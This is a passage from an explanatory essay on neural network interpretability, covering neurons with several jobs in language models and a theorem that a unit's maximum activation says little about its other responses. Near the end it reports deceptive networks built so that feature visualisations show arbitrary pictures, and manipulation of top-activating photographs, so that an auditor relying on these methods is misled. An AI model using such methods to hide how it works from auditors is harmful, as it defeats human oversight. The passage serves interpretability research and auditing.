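Cammarata also proposes a reason why one neuron can respond to patterns that seem unrelated. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last patterns look unrelated. A vision unit that developed this way could still produce a blended visualisation, which wouldn't show the steps in between.

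Figures from language models are only indirect evidence about vision networks. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and come from an informal essay. They depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job.

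Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a related model with more systematic methods. They found that most neurons have either a single function or one that matters far more than the others, but some have several. Working from short descriptions of the neurons, their AI agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is close to activation maximisation for text, except that a readable description guides the search.

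*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to a different part of the argument, the claim that a model needs few of its neurons at once. Across 23 models, larger ones needed more neurons for each token than smaller ones, but a smaller share of their total. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate but plans to.

The figure of about 1% from Shone and Dunlap describes what a neuron adds to a language model's output, not what activates it. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Feature visualisation shows only what activates a unit, so an equivalent unit in a vision network would seem to mix unrelated things. A low rate of mixed outputs is therefore compatible with many blended visualisations.

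### What a maximum can tell

Even if we knew the source of every detail in a visualisation, we might not be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that we can infer little about those responses from the unit's maximum alone.

A unit can be modelled as a function f that gives each possible image x an activation between 0 and 1. A person receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activations themselves, f_max and f_min. This is a generous assumption, since real searches find only local peaks. The person then predicts f(x) for new images using any rule.

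One simple rule is to predict the halfway point, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image. Its error is at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the person knows that the function is a neural network. For any network and any rule, there is another network with the same two extreme images and activations on which the rule's largest error is at least that big.

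An example with a single input shows why. Let x run from 0 to 1, and consider two units that both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first rises slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.99, then steeply to 1. The second rises steeply to 0.99 at x = 0.01, then slowly to 1. Their extremes are identical, but at x = 0.5 the first outputs about 0.005 and the second about 0.995. A prediction based only on the extremes would be the same for both units, so it must be wrong by at least about 0.495 for one of them. Sharper bends in the curves bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

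Both functions always increase and consist of straight pieces, so knowing that a function has these properties wouldn't help. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for convex functions and for networks trained to minimise their average error on a set of examples. They also show that in most cases it is impossible to guarantee even the easier prediction of whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

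Even a linear function of two pixels has this problem. The functions 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b are pixel values between 0 and 1, are both lowest when the two pixels are 0 and highest when both are 1. But when a is 1 and b is 0, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The best image therefore shows that both pixels increase the output, but not which one matters more.

This example depends on which images the search allows. If the search limits each pixel separately, the best image for a linear unit pushes every pixel to an extreme, which shows only the sign of each weight. If it instead allows any image at a fixed distance from an image of zeros, the best image is proportional to the weights and shows their relative sizes. The unit's highest and lowest activations then give the scale of the weights and the constant. So a constraint can make a maximum more informative if the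 unit is linear, but a deep network is not linear over the whole range of images.

A known limit on how fast the activation can change would also help. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance between images. Every image within a distance of 5 of the image with the highest activation then has an activation of at least 0.5. But two 224 × 224 colour images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.25 are about 97 apart. To guarantee an activation of at least 0.5 at that distance, the limit would have to be about 0.005. Adversarial training makes activations change more slowly, at least for small changes to photographs, but it doesn't by itself prove a limit for all images.

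The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a misleading alternative exists, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce it. It also concerns the largest error over all possible images, so a rule could fail on an image of random static and still predict well for photographs.

People predict better than chance. In the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues, participants chose the right photograph in 82% of trials with visualisations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they had several visualisations for each unit, saw only photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range, and could assume that similar-looking images have similar effects. That assumption is often reasonable for trained networks, but it doesn't follow from the maximum alone.

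The worst case can also occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues built several deceptive networks, including a modified InceptionV1 whose class outputs produced arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, when visualised. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone who controls a network can therefore hide how it works from an auditor who relies on visualisations. The theorem does not establish how often visualisations mislead when nobody has manipulated the network, and only experiments can answer that.

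Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest explanations, not to confirm them, and combining them with photographs and other methods. Photographs add evidence about how a unit responds below its maximum, especially if they include some that activate it weakly or moderately. But they can also be used to deceive, since other researchers have shown that someone with access to the network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. For stronger guarantees, Geirhos and colleagues suggest either abandoning activation maximisation or building networks whose structure makes a maximum more informative, for example by making them more linear.
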